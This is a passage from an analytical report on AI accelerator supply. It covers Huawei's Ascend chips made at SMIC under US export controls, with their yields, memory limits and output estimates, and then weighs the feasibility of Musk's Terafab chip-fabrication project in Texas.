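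The extra steps raise costs and leave fewer working chips. If a process has 100 more steps than a competitor's and each ruins 0.1% of the dies, the extra steps ruin about 10% of the dies. A layer that needs four exposures instead of one occupies a lithography machine for four times as long. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes around eight months from bare wafer to finished package, compared with about three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Engineers therefore wait longer to find out whether a process change worked, so yields improve more slowly.

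SMIC and Huawei do not publish yields, and outside estimates are unreliable. In late 2024, Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024) reported persistent yield and reliability problems on SMIC's 7nm lines. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40% for Ascend chips, double that of a year earlier. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026), a July column on a Chinese technology site, puts the 2025 yield at just over 50% and the cost of a wafer at 40 to 50% above TSMC's, but gives little sourcing for either. In November 2026, a supply-chain source told the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, that yields were close to ideal on small chips but would take time to improve on large ones.

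Huawei's designers seem to have adjusted to this by using smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, the main model of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect rate, under the simple model of random defects used earlier for Rubin, 18% of the larger Ascend dies and 35% of the smaller ones would be flawless. A wafer would yield about 14 flawless larger dies or 50 flawless smaller ones, so the smaller dies would give Huawei roughly twice as much good silicon per wafer.

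### TSMC dies through an intermediary

Many of the Ascends that Huawei sold in this period used dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that has denied any business relationship with Huawei. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend and found a TSMC die, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* cites an estimate of nearly three million dies. That is plausible, since at $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for about four million dies of this size. Nearly three million dies would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, which use two each.

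The episode shows how hard it is for a foundry to enforce a rule about who ends up with a chip, since a layout file does not identify the final customer. The episode also makes Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 a poor measure of what SMIC could make.

### Chinese memory

Huawei has also relied on stockpiles of foreign HBM. Before the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, many of them an older type from Samsung. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

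CXMT is expanding its HBM production fast from a low base. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis' estimate that CXMT allocated 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will allocate 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. Turning wafers into usable stacks takes months and involves many losses, so the increase will reach Huawei late.

Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two products that use the same processor dies. The 950DT is for generating answers, and the 950PR is for processing users' requests. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to the kind used in phones. Its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT.

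### How many Ascends, and how good

Published figures for Huawei's Ascend output in 2026 vary by a factor of about two. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, enough for about 800,000 two-die chips. Another forecast from late 2025 was about one million units. Epoch AI's median estimate, based on the memory available, is 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei also expects 1.5 million.

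| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors. But even large errors in these figures would hardly affect the comparison with NVIDIA. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, and NVIDIA's at 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4% of NVIDIA's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

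| | Ascend 950DT | NVIDIA H100 (2022) | NVIDIA B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations (trillion a second) | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| 4-bit operations (trillion a second) | 2,000 | not supported | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |

The 950DT looks much better on bandwidth than on arithmetic. If it sells for around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 for $40,000, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. NVIDIA would still have an advantage in software, because Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, is much less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it went back to NVIDIA even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

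Huawei has moved up the launch of its next Ascend chips. The 960DT, the training version, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the 960DT is three quarters early, and that Huawei admitted at the event where it announced the new dates that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, so most of the improvement has to come from more or larger dies in each package. Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to NVIDIA's B200, released in late 2024, until the 970 arrives in late 2028.

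### Linking many weak chips

Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, so every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. NVIDIA's comparable unit has 72 GPUs in one rack. Copper wires are good enough inside a rack, but Huawei has to convert the signals to light and back to cover the distances between racks. This takes 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per accelerator.

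SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200s but drew nearly four times the power, about 560 kilowatts compared with 145. It therefore used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. Compared with enough GB200s to do that work, it drew about 320 kilowatts more, which would cost about $220,000 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, or only 3% of the roughly $8 million that press reports gave as the system's price. A country with plenty of power stations and too few good chips can reasonably accept the higher power use, but a data centre with a fixed power supply would get less than half as much computing from CloudMatrix systems as from GB200s.

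The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to link up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so it arranges them in tiers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a system. Data sent between distant chips shares links with other traffic and may have to wait. Programmers can avoid much of the delay by keeping the heaviest communication between neighbours, and some large language models suit this well because each piece of text uses only a few parts of the model. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the system handles other workloads. Supply is also limited, since Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DT chips in 2026 would fill only 39 full-size systems.

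### The queue at SMIC

Other Chinese designers need the same wafers. Cambricon, the best known of them, aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026 and has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity and HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Liang and Li (2026) consider manufacturing capacity a more immediate problem for China than design ability in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. An analyst told the Economic Observer that Chinese fabs had already allotted nearly all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. The newspaper's supply-chain source expects Huawei to deliver the most accelerators that year, followed by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with the rest far behind. The 钛媒体 column gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's 7nm capacity and Cambricon about 10%, but it also gives Huawei 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month,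 which is only 21%.

The reason for the wafer shortage is unclear. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from September 2025, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2026. At the illustrative defect rate above, all of Huawei's 950s would take about 3,600 wafers a month, the 910Cs at most another 5,100, and 40 million phone processors about 10,400. Together they would use around a third of SMIC's forecast capacity. If these figures are right, memory limits Huawei much more than wafers do, as both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis believe. Smaller designers' complaints suggest either that SMIC's real capacity or yield is lower than estimated, or that favoured customers have reserved more wafers than they can use.

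A new American rule has made the queue longer. Since January 2025, the US had required foundries to treat any chip at 16nm or below as a restricted data-centre chip unless someone showed otherwise. Chinese designers could usually avoid the restriction if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 the US government ended this option for designers with headquarters or a parent company in China. These designers now need an official classification in advance or a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

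TSMC responded by halting some Chinese orders, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Customers without a licence will mostly have to use TSMC's 28nm and 40nm processes, with no HBM or advanced packaging. Designers of phone and car chips now face a problem similar to Huawei's, and some are considering SMIC, though moving a design there takes months. Investors reacted badly, and shares in Biren, an accelerator start-up, fell by almost 25% on 25 November.

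SMIC can't expand quickly to meet this demand. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reports that some machines take more than 24 months to arrive. In the third quarter, SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity, most of which is for older kinds of chip, and postponed some engineering runs to fill urgent orders.

Fabs linked to Huawei may add capacity sooner. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* summarises SemiAnalysis' view that these fabs could rival or overtake SMIC's, and adds that Huawei has launched a chip toolmaker, SiCarrier. Some of these fabs are not under export controls, so they can buy machines more easily. But Cambricon would have good reason to hesitate before sending its designs to a fab linked to its largest competitor.

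### A protected rival, or a much smaller one?

Some observers think the controls have backfired by giving Huawei and SMIC a market without foreign competition, and there is considerable evidence for this view. Jensen Huang said NVIDIA's share in China had dropped to zero, and Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC had record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. SMIC has also been raising prices, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) attributes its captive AI market to American sanctions. Chinese AI companies now have to make their software work on Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company was training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips.

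Huawei has moved into fabs, tools and memory because it could no longer buy what it needed, so its integration is weak evidence that one company does these jobs better than several. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2020, and some of this expansion would have happened anyway.

The evidence that controls hold down volume is stronger. Huawei had an accelerator that was competitive on paper in 2019, and Epoch AI estimates that it is now about four years behind. If Huawei still accounted for 14% of TSMC's revenue, it would be buying about $25 billion of chips a year, roughly twice what SMIC earns from all its customers. TSMC's shortage might have kept Huawei's share lower than that. The 2020 rule is also only one of several causes, along with the lack of EUV machines and the later restrictions on HBM. But it is hard to see how Huawei would have made fewer accelerators with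 access to TSMC than without it.

Both effects can grow at the same time. The November rule also restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, which sends more customers to Huawei and SMIC but doesn't help them produce more. Huawei and SMIC can charge higher prices and invest the money in new fabs, while Chinese AI companies end up with less computing power.

The balance could shift around 2030. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It reports a 54% gain in density on a 2026 phone chip, but does not plan to use the method in an Ascend until 2030 because large, hot dies are much harder to stack. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, which NVIDIA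 is on course to exceed in 2026.

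## Terafab: a plan to combine chip design and manufacturing again

Huawei moved into manufacturing because it could no longer buy chips from TSMC. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wants both companies to make chips even though they can still buy them from TSMC and Samsung. Their project, Terafab, would combine processor and memory production, advanced packaging and testing on one site in Grimes County, Texas. It would make AI chips only for Musk's companies, for use in Tesla's cars and robots and in data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*.

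In March 2026 Musk announced two chip factories in Austin, but by May SpaceX was proposing a much larger site in Grimes County (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). The formal announcement came on 6 August. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) describes a plant of 100 million square feet, with 3,000 jobs in the first phase. Hong (2026) notes that the plant would be more than five times the size of the world's largest building.

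| Sum | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Minimum investment by the end of 2030 | In a signed county agreement that SpaceX can end |
| $16.8 billion | First phase | Announced in August |
| $55 billion | Initial phases | In a county notice from May |
| $119 billion | All phases | Possible total in the same notice |

*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the investment blog Cape Fear Advisors, gives the most detailed account of the public records. It reports that SpaceX can leave the county agreement at any time on 30 days' notice. Leaving would have cost about $10 million in July, and the cost rises as SpaceX builds because the company would have to repay up to three years of tax relief.

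Tesla's obligations are even less clear. In May SpaceX told investors that the project was in "very early stages", with no financial terms or binding commitments between the two companies (Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026)).

### What the companies have built and ordered

Construction began in April at Tesla's Austin campus, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*. The Austin plant is a research fab for trying out manufacturing methods. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026) puts its cost at roughly $3 billion and its capacity at a few thousand wafers a month. Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, described concrete foundations at a Terafab site in Texas in late September.

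Terafab has reportedly started ordering machines from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. The South Korean company Hanmi has reportedly won an order for packaging equipment (Li, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab*). Terafab's first EUV lithography machine should arrive in mid-2027 but may sit idle until the research fab is ready, according to *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (Tom's Hardware).

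The rest of the project is only planned. Musk told investors in October that Terafab aimed to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028, with "big error bars" (Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). Terafab has told equipment makers informally that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 of them for memory. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* compares the memory portion to Samsung's entire DRAM capacity.

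### Intel's part

Intel joined the project in April. Counterpoint Research's *Intel's TeraFab Win Signals a New Era for IFS* (2026) called this a landmark win for Intel's foundry business, but it was not yet clear whether Intel would run a fab, sell wafers or only license its technology. In October Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed that Terafab would license Intel's 14A process and that Musk's team would build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Intel would therefore earn money from 14A without paying for the fab, and Musk's companies would bear the cost of poor yields.

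Terafab's managers have also talked to TSMC. TSMC will not license its processes, but it might help build and maintain the plant in return for being able to rent space there. Shilov (2026), in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, reports that Musk denied TSMC would take over the project but raised the idea of subletting a cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses a fab's machines.

Intel has not finished developing 14A. In May it expected to make trial batches in 2028 and large volumes in 2029, according to SemiWiki. In July it committed to volume production in 2028. Even on the faster schedule, Terafab would have to start volume production with the new process, in a new building, at about the same time as Intel.

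### What $16.8 billion would buy

The consultancy IBS estimated in 2023 that a 2nm fab able to process 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion. At that rate, $16.8 billion would pay for capacity of about 30,000 wafers a month, with nothing left for memory or packaging. The budget is enough for a modest leading-edge fab, but not for the integrated plant in the announcement, unless the first phase includes only a small amount of logic, memory and packaging capacity.

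The larger sums look less realistic. About 300,000 of the million wafers a month would be for processors. At IBS's rate, the processor fabs alone would cost $168 billion, well above the $119 billion for all phases. Analysts made a similar objection in May, according to Reuters' *SpaceX files plan for $55 billion Terafab chip facility in Texas* (2026). Musk's companies would have to build far more cheaply than anyone else or accept much lower output.

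SpaceX can probably afford the first phase. Its capital spending was $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, though it lost $541 million, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). But SpaceX will have to fund Terafab alongside its data centres. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity in September 2026, and in October Musk said he would be surprised if it had less than 13 by the end of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that this expansion would cost at least $225 billion in 2027.

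Public subsidies are small by comparison. Texas has offered a $30 million grant, and SpaceX has applied for about $1.66 billion in relief from school taxes through 2046. Musk's projects may face closer scrutiny after Democrats won the Texas elections in November, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 鉅亨網's *#Terafab 新聞*. Also in November, officials in another Texas county rejected a SpaceX request for tax relief. Losing this support would be a minor setback for Terafab.

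### Would Musk's companies fill the fabs?

Musk's main argument for Terafab is that his companies will eventually need more chips than the whole industry can make. Just Auto reported in March that he thanked his suppliers Samsung, TSMC and Micron but said demand would outgrow what they could make. Terafab's stated goal is to make enough chips each year that together they would use one terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, of power. The companies have not said when they will need that many.

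The goal of a terawatt a year would require roughly 500 million accelerators and 27 million wafers, twice as many wafers as TSMC shipped in 2024. This rough estimate assumes that each accelerator uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and contains two large dies, and that each wafer yields 37 good dies. Under the same assumptions, the reported plan for 300,000 processor wafers a month would supply only about 133 gigawatts a year.

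SpaceX's nearer-term targets are a better guide to whether the first phase would be busy. Adding 10 gigawatts a year would take about 270,000 wafers, or three-quarters of what a 30,000-wafer-a-month fab could process, which is busy enough for owning a fab to make sense. But SpaceX added only 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, and it fills its data centres with NVIDIA's chips. To keep the fab that busy, SpaceX would have to replace many of those chips with Terafab's or put data centres in orbit on a scale that nobody has tried.

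Tesla's cars would not make up the difference. Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025. If each car needed two chips and each wafer yielded 100 chips, the cars would need 32,000 wafers a year, under a tenth of the first phase's capacity. Robots could add much more demand, but only if Tesla sells many millions of them.

The first phase therefore depends on SpaceX roughly meeting its own forecasts, and the full plan depends on markets that barely exist. If these forecasts prove too high, Terafab could try to sell its spare capacity, but it would need customers willing to hand their designs to Musk's companies.

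### Machines, engineers and time

Terafab has to get its EUV machines from ASML. If each processor wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a machine manages 75,000 a month, a fab processing 30,000 wafers a month would need eight machines, which ASML could supply if it gave Terafab some priority. The processor lines in the full plan would need 80, nearly twice as many as ASML sold in 2024, although ASML has been expanding. Musk says ASML and other toolmakers will speed up their deliveries (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*), which may delay machines for other chipmakers.

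Experienced engineers may be harder to get. Tesla has hired Gary Jiang, who spent nearly 18 years at Intel, as Terafab's director (TechNews' *聘英特爾 18 年資歷經理人任總監，Elon Musk 千億美元 Terafab 計畫展開*, 2026). Jiang had worked on installing machines for Intel's 18A process. That experience is useful, but a fab needs hundreds of people who can find out why wafers are failing. TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab partly because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, even though it could send people from Taiwan.

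Other companies' experience suggests that the 2028 target is much too early:

- **A new fab with a mature process.** TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. It used a version of a process that it had run in Taiwan since 2020.
- **A licensed process in an existing fab.** GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14nm process in April 2014. AMD launched its first graphics chips made on it in June 2016.
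- **A licensed process in a new company.** The Japanese company Rapidus agreed to develop IBM's 2nm technology in December 2022 and showed its first working transistors in July 2025. It plans volume production in 2027 but still has no committed volume customer, according to James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

Terafab has less than two years to do what took GlobalFoundries more than two, and it also has to construct the building. But it has an advantage over Rapidus because it has customers from the start.

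Raising yields would take more time. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *Intel Joins Elon Musk’s Fab Project* estimated in spring 2026 that about 65% of Intel's 18A chips worked, up from just over 60% a quarter earlier. In November, about 19 months after Intel began trial production, Tan put the figure at 70%. If Terafab processed its first 14A wafers in January 2028 and improved as fast as Intel did, it would reach 70% around August 2029. Large accelerator dies would take longer. Terafab could make a few chips in 2028, but it is unlikely to produce useful volumes before late 2029.

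People who know chip manufacturing disagree about the project, and most have a commercial interest in it. Tan, whose company stands to earn licence fees, told investors in Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that he could "think of no better partners than Elon Musk" for finding unconventional ways to make chips. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that equipment suppliers doubt both the schedule and the demand. Their doubts carry more weight because they would profit from a building boom. TSMC's C. C. Wei, a competitor, allows five to seven years for a new process. A licence should save Terafab part of that time, but it would still have to learn to run the process.

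Musk's supporters can point out that SpaceX built reusable rockets when established companies doubted they would be profitable, and that xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first large data centre in about four months. The rockets, which took SpaceX more than a decade, are the better comparison for Terafab, because engineers assemble a data centre from finished machines.

Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* makes the engineering case that designers at a single site could test their ideas against the limits of the factory sooner, with fewer companies to consult. This is the strongest argument for integration, and Terafab might eventually see these benefits. In the first few years, however, its engineers will do best to copy Intel's process as closely as they can, because changing the process while learning it would make failures much harder to trace.

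### The missing memory process

Memory is the weakest part of the plan. It accounts for 70% of the wafers Terafab reportedly wants to process, and the 14A licence does not help, because 14A is a process for logic chips and Intel stopped making DRAM in the 1980s. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have the necessary technology but little reason to license it to a company that wants to match Samsung's output.

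Developing a memory process from scratch would be slow. China's CXMT, founded in 2016 with state support, took about three years to make its first DRAM and was making only small amounts of high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. Unless a memory maker joins the project, Terafab will probably have to buy its memory, as other accelerator designers do.

### Other ways to get the chips

SpaceX could instead prepay a foundry. Owning a fab is cheaper only if Musk's team learns to run it well and keeps it busy. Press reports put the price of a 2nm wafer at about $30,000, so $16.8 billion would buy 560,000 wafers. A fab that cost the same could process about 1.8 million in five years, or $9,300 of construction cost per wafer, before wages, materials and licence fees. If the fab were half full and half as many chips worked as at TSMC, the construction cost of as many good chips as one TSMC wafer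 yields would rise to $37,000.

Prepaying does not help much if the foundry refuses to expand as much as the customer wants. SpaceX could then pay for a dedicated plant that TSMC, Samsung or Intel would run. SpaceX would still bear the cost of idle machines, but experienced engineers would be responsible for yields. Tesla's AI6 contract with Samsung is already close to this arrangement.

For the first phase, a dedicated plant looks like the better choice. It would probably produce chips sooner, and SpaceX could still learn enough to build its own fab later. Licensing makes more sense if no foundry will build on the scale Musk wants, or if his engineers can build fabs much more cheaply. He has good evidence that capacity is scarce, but none yet that his companies can build or run a fab for less.

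### What to look for by the end of 2028

| By | Evidence for the plan | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | The Austin fab makes working test chips on 14A | Its EUV machine is still idle |
| Mid-2028 | Engineers are installing machines in Grimes County, and a memory maker has licensed its process | The building is unfinished, or Terafab has no source of memory technology |
| End of 2028 | Grimes County processes at least 10,000 wafers a month, with yields close to Intel's | Terafab makes only small batches in Austin |

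A one-year delay would be weak evidence against the idea, since experienced chipmakers often miss their dates by that much. If Intel's own 14A production were late, Terafab's engineers would not be to blame, but the plan would suffer because it depends on a single licensor. It would be more worrying if Intel's fabs were making 14A chips in volume and Terafab could not do so with the same process and machines.

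The number of wafers, the size of the dies and the share of dies that work would be much better evidence of Terafab's progress than an announcement of "volume production", which would prove little by itself because the term has no fixed meaning. Tesla's next orders would also be much better evidence, because Tesla should be moving production of its chips from Samsung and TSMC to Terafab if the project is going well.
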